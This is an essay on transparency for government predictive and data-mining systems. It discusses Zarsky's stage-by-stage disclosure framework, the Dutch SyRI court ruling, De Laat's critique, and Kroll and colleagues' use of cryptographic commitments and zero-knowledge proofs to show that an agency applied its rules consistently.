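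An algorithm can legitimately make one kind of error more often than another. Wrongly refusing food stamps to a hungry family is worse than wrongly granting them to a family that doesn't qualify, so a welfare agency should prefer the second error. Differences in error rates between groups are harder to justify, and an average can hide them. For example, an overall error rate of 10% is compatible with 3% in one group and 35% in another. Two groups can also have similar total error rates but different kinds of errors. COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, more often wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to.

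If the agency can't justify a suspicious pattern, it has to disclose more, perhaps with only an oversight body seeing the parts that people could game. The pattern can also cast doubt on the agency's case for secrecy. Gaming is harmful because it lets more offenders escape, so an agency whose model already misses a great many offenders needs to explain why preventing gaming justifies keeping the model secret.

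The test sensibly shifts the burden of proof, but it has two weaknesses. First, the agency produces the figures. Cofone and Strandburg distrust its claims about gaming, and they should be equally wary of its claims about its own errors unless someone else checks them. Second, a false-positive rate can mean the share of honest people who are flagged or the share of flagged people who are honest. Cofone and Strandburg criticise PredPol, a policing program, for having over 99% false positives, which makes sense only as a share of its alerts. Where offenders are rare, the first rate can be low even when the second is high, so an agency should have to publish both rather than choose the flattering one.

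### The SyRI case

A Dutch court has ruled on the government's refusal to reveal a model of this kind. SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) was a system for detecting benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), municipalities, benefit agencies, the tax administration and certain other bodies could ask the social affairs minister to link their files on work, tax, property, housing, fines and other matters. The system then produced reports on people it flagged as worth investigating. The authorities did not notify those people individually, although anyone could ask whether there was a report about them.

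The fear of gaming had some basis. In an earlier project, in 2005, the authorities had compared welfare recipients' stated living situations with water consumption in 65 municipalities. A claimant who only pretended to live at an address could have beaten that check by leaving a tap running. But changing one's tax history or hiding a house is much harder. The agencies could also counter gaming by adjusting the risk models as they went along, according to a summary of the case by ESCR-Net, a human rights network.

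At the hearing, the state refused to give meaningful information about how SyRI inferred possible fraud. Human Rights Watch (2020) reported that the court was not persuaded the state had to hide how the risk model worked. The judges weighed the aim of fighting fraud against the intrusion into people's private lives and found SyRI "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The legislation therefore violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life.

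The ruling did not require the state to publish everything. The court objected that the legislation gave no insight into the risk indicators and the model, and lacked enough other safeguards to compensate. A government with stronger independent checks could perhaps keep some details secret. Still, the court used a right to privacy to question secrecy about the model itself, while Zarsky had thought in his companion chapter that privacy gave very little support to disclosure at that stage. He was considering people's control over their data, whereas the court asked whether the state could justify intruding on them at all. The court could not answer that without knowing more about what the state was doing.

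SyRI also shows that hiding a model does not prevent stigma. Of 21 completed projects that used SyRI or its forerunners, 19 focused on particular neighbourhoods. Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR* describes a substantial risk of discrimination and stigmatisation for people living in these "problem neighbourhoods". The risk came largely from the government's choice of neighbourhoods, which residents could know without seeing the risk indicators.

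Parliament had done little to check SyRI. OpenGlobalRights reports that pilot projects ran for nearly a decade with no specific legal basis, and that Parliament then passed legislation without meaningful debate, despite harsh criticism from the data protection authority. Several legislators later had trouble remembering their part in it when a newspaper asked them. The lawsuit had more effect. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, Rotterdam and several other municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case, and the government did not appeal against the judgment.

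## What did Zarsky recommend, and how have later scholars used and disputed it?

A government that accepts a ruling like the one on SyRI still has to decide what to publish and what to show only to a few people. Part VI of *Transparent Predictions* offers a policy framework for that decision. Zarsky also made recommendations for each of the four stages of data mining in the companion chapter, *Transparency in data mining*.

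Zarsky warns that the chapter's recommendations are general, and that three things could change them in a particular case. Disclosure may be too costly or technically difficult. The democratic arguments for it may be unusually strong, for instance where a programme threatens free speech. The danger that disclosure will help people evade the law also varies between programmes.

| Stage | What the public would see | What only some people would see |
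|---|---|---|
| Collection | The list of datasets | Methods of matching records (internal auditors and selected experts); personal data (the person concerned) |
| Analysis | Policy decisions, especially how much error the agency accepts | The software (selected outside experts) |
| Usage | No patterns | The patterns, in a form that officials can interpret |
| Feedback | Studies of missed offenders, effects on minorities and the value of the data | |

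### The reasons behind the recommendations

Publicity would do little to improve how the agency matches records. Experts could improve it, but the agency can consult them privately. An internal audit might miss the mistake in the café owner's file, so she still needs to see her own records.

Zarsky is most critical of current practice at the analysis stage, where he would release the software to experts from across the industry. They could not share the code commercially, but they could tell the public if they found a hidden agenda. Danaher's objection about vetted contractors has less force here because contractors, unlike these experts, normally have to keep quiet. Much would depend on who chose the experts, since an agency could avoid those most likely to object.

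The decisions about error should be public, and Zarsky connects them with two technical terms, "support" and "confidence". Suppose that 2,000 of a million tax returns combine a high share of cash sales with a sudden drop in income, and that 500 of those 2,000 understate income. The support for this pattern is the share of all returns that both match it and understate income, 500 in a million or 0.05%. The confidence is the share of matching returns that understate income, 500 in 2,000 or 25%. An agency that requires a confidence of at least 20% will use the pattern and flag three honest people for every evader it catches this way, while an agency that requires 30% will discard it. People can argue about the right threshold without knowing the pattern, and knowing the threshold doesn't help anyone avoid an audit.

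At the usage stage, Zarsky accepts that agencies will keep the patterns secret. He thinks the arguments for publishing them are strong, but that a call to do so "has no chance – and probably with good reason", because people would use them to escape detection. He asks instead that officials be able to interpret every process, even if this makes it less efficient. He argues that officials will hesitate to rely on a ridiculous factor because secrets leak, and that people whom the system flags will at least know that someone is looking into the matter.

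These are weak substitutes for disclosure. Fear of leaks restrains officials only if they expect the agency to fail to keep its secrets. Knowing that an official understands the reasons is also worth much less than hearing them. The claimant who lost her refund would still not learn why the system singled her out, despite Zarsky's own argument from autonomy. He can't easily make an exception for her, because he says in a footnote that an agency willing to reveal its strategy to the people it flags would struggle to justify hiding it from everyone else.

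He also decides against requiring a theory of causation. The requirement would slow the agency down, and an explanation of why florists cheat would stigmatise them more than a bare correlation, even if the explanation was leaked rather than published. The requirement also wouldn't reliably stop an agency from using a bad pattern, because people can think up a cause for almost anything.

For the feedback stage, Zarsky wants governments to do new research on how many offenders the system misses, how it affects minorities, and whether the data help to predict behaviour at all. Almost every reason for disclosure supports this recommendation. Cofone and Strandburg later based their test of agencies' claims about gaming on much the same information.

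### What transparency cannot cure

An agency that followed all this advice might still not be justified in using its system. Zarsky ends the chapter by asking whether it is wise to give a government such a powerful tool. He lists other complaints: that prediction doesn't work, makes too many mistakes, discriminates, discourages lawful behaviour (a chilling effect) and spreads to new uses.

Disclosure helps with some of these problems. If an agency has to announce each new use, it may be more reluctant to add one. But learning of a bad practice doesn't give people the power to end it. Disclosure could even make a chilling effect worse, since a taxpayer who learns that the IRS mines social media may post less about her business even though she owes nothing.

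Part VII of *Transparent Predictions* calls for other regulatory responses to the risks that transparency can't mitigate. For example, a legislature could forbid an agency to use certain kinds of data, or could restrict a system to the purpose it was built for.

### De Laat's objection

De Laat adopted the article's three stages and its list of audiences, but he rejected Zarsky's attempt to match each reason for disclosure to particular stages. De Laat calls this "a futile exercise" for machine learning because the stages depend so heavily on one another.

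His example is a university that trains a model on past applicants whom its staff have labelled fit or unfit. If the staff were prejudiced against women, some of the labels are wrong, and the model will learn the prejudice. The model may also be less accurate for a group that has few records or whose records contain more errors. A woman whom the model rejects can't tell whether it is fair unless she also knows where the labels came from. He therefore argues that an organisation can account for its model only by accounting for every stage of the process.

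This is a good objection to part of Zarsky's scheme. Zarsky thought a person harmed by a prediction had very little claim to information about the collection stage, because that stage was so remote from the decision. But the data can be the reason for the decision. GAO noticed that the IRS plans future audits using past ones in which the taxpayer never replied. An explanation of why the agency flagged someone could be seriously incomplete without that fact.

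De Laat starts from a presumption that organisations should open every stage to the public, then makes exceptions. He would withhold the datasets because they contain private information, and the models because people could game them or use them to stigmatise others. He works out which stage each argument against disclosure applies to. If the harms of disclosure differ from stage to stage, the benefits presumably do too.

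De Laat concludes that, for now, only oversight bodies should have full transparency. They could demand whole databases, the model and its proxies, but would have to keep them confidential. Individuals would be entitled to a full explanation of decisions about them. He would open algorithms to the public later, if designers learned to make them both intelligible and hard to manipulate.

De Laat's proposal gives the person affected more than Zarsky's chapter does and puts less emphasis on informing the public, but the two proposals are mostly compatible. De Laat's arguments against public disclosure concern complete datasets and models. They don't apply to publishing a list of datasets, a tolerated error rate or a study of effects on minorities, so a government could publish all of these and also set up his oversight body.

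The explanations are harder to reconcile with secrecy. De Laat thinks they would help people game the system only to a very limited extent, but this depends on what they contain. One technique he describes estimates how far a person's data would have to change before the model put them in the other category. Someone refused a loan could use that estimate to see what to improve, but a tax evader could use it to avoid the next audit. A list of the main factors, without thresholds, would be less useful to an evader. American credit bureaus must already give consumers such a list of the key factors that lowered their scores on request.

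### Proving that an agency followed its own rule

If oversight is private, the public has to trust that the model the inspectors saw is the one the agency uses. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) gives American voting systems as an example of how the two can differ. Many jurisdictions require certified software, but officials have often used a newer, uncertified version for its extra features or bug fixes.

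Kroll and colleagues, who come from computer science, law and policy, argue that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Their argument doesn't rely on Zarsky's stages. Disclosure is often insufficient because even experts struggle to predict what a program will do from its code, and because the code doesn't prove that the agency ran it in a particular case. Testing a secret program from outside, by changing the inputs and comparing the results, is weaker still, because it may show that the results differ without showing why. Disclosure is often unnecessary because an agency can use cryptography to prove certain facts about a program while keeping it secret.

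Above all, they want an agency to prove that it applied the same rule to everyone and fixed the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect. They call this procedural regularity. Without it, a corrupt tax authority could choose a victim, guess what her return would look like and write a rule to catch her.

Their first tool is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. The agency takes the file that contains its rule, *P*, and a secret key, *r*, and computes a short code:

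*c* = Commit(*P*, *r*).

The agency publishes the code *c*, perhaps in a newspaper, and keeps the rule *P* and the key *r* secret. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the agency cannot, in practice, find a different rule and key that would produce the same code. If a court later orders the agency to hand over *P* and *r*, the court can recompute *c* and confirm that the agency had this rule when it published the code.

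The agency could still cheat by committing to a meaningless file, or by refusing to hand over the key. Kroll and colleagues therefore add zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. In a common illustration, a colour-blind woman has two balls, one red and one green, which look the same to her. A friend wants to convince her that they differ. She hides them behind her back, chooses whether to swap them, then shows them to him and asks whether she did. If the balls were identical, he could only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times out of 20 would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers she can be confident that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which is red.

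In a tax case, the agency would publish three commitments: *A* to its rule *P*, *B* to the taxpayer's data *x*, and *C* to the result *y*. It would then prove that *P*(*x*) = *y* without revealing *P*, *x* or *y*. The taxpayer, or a charity acting for her, could check the proof by computer. If her neighbour's proof used the same *A*, she would know that the agency had applied the same rule to both. The publication date of *A* would show that the rule was older than her return.

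The proof would not show whether the data were correct. If the agency had mixed another woman's bank account into the café owner's file, the proof would still succeed, because the rule does produce a flag from those data. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the proof also would not show that the rule was a good one. An agency can prove some facts about its rule, such as that changing the gender in a person's file would leave her score unchanged. But the IRS doesn't record race, so its selection rules could probably have passed a similar test for race even while it was auditing Black taxpayers far more often than others.

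Random audits need an extra safeguard, because an official can rerun a computerised draw until it picks the person he wants. In a similar case, an American court convicted an employee of the Multi-State Lottery Association of installing software on the system that controlled the draw and using what he learned to buy winning tickets.

Kroll and colleagues propose generating all the random numbers in a draw from one starting value, called a seed, so that anyone who has the seed can repeat the draw. To prevent the agency from controlling the seed, it would combine a number the agency committed to in advance with numbers from other sources, such as a trusted third party and the participants. They apply their methods to the State Department's annual lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas, and the same approach would suit a tax agency that audits some returns at random.

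If a model learns continuously, the agency could publish a new commitment for each version, but this would prove only that it had applied each version consistently. Two people with identical returns could still get different results a week apart, and both proofs would be valid.

Cryptography also can't settle what the rule should be. Legislators often leave a law vague because they disagree or can't foresee every case, and they expect courts and agencies to work out the details. When an agency automates its decisions, a programmer who knows little about the policy and isn't accountable to voters may work them out instead. Kroll and colleagues suggest that legislators and agencies specify in advance which properties the software must have, and that programmers design it so that an agency can prove the software has them. A tax agency would then have to decide, before anyone wrote the program,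 how many honest people it was willing to flag for each evader, and it could publish that figure when people asked how much error it accepts.
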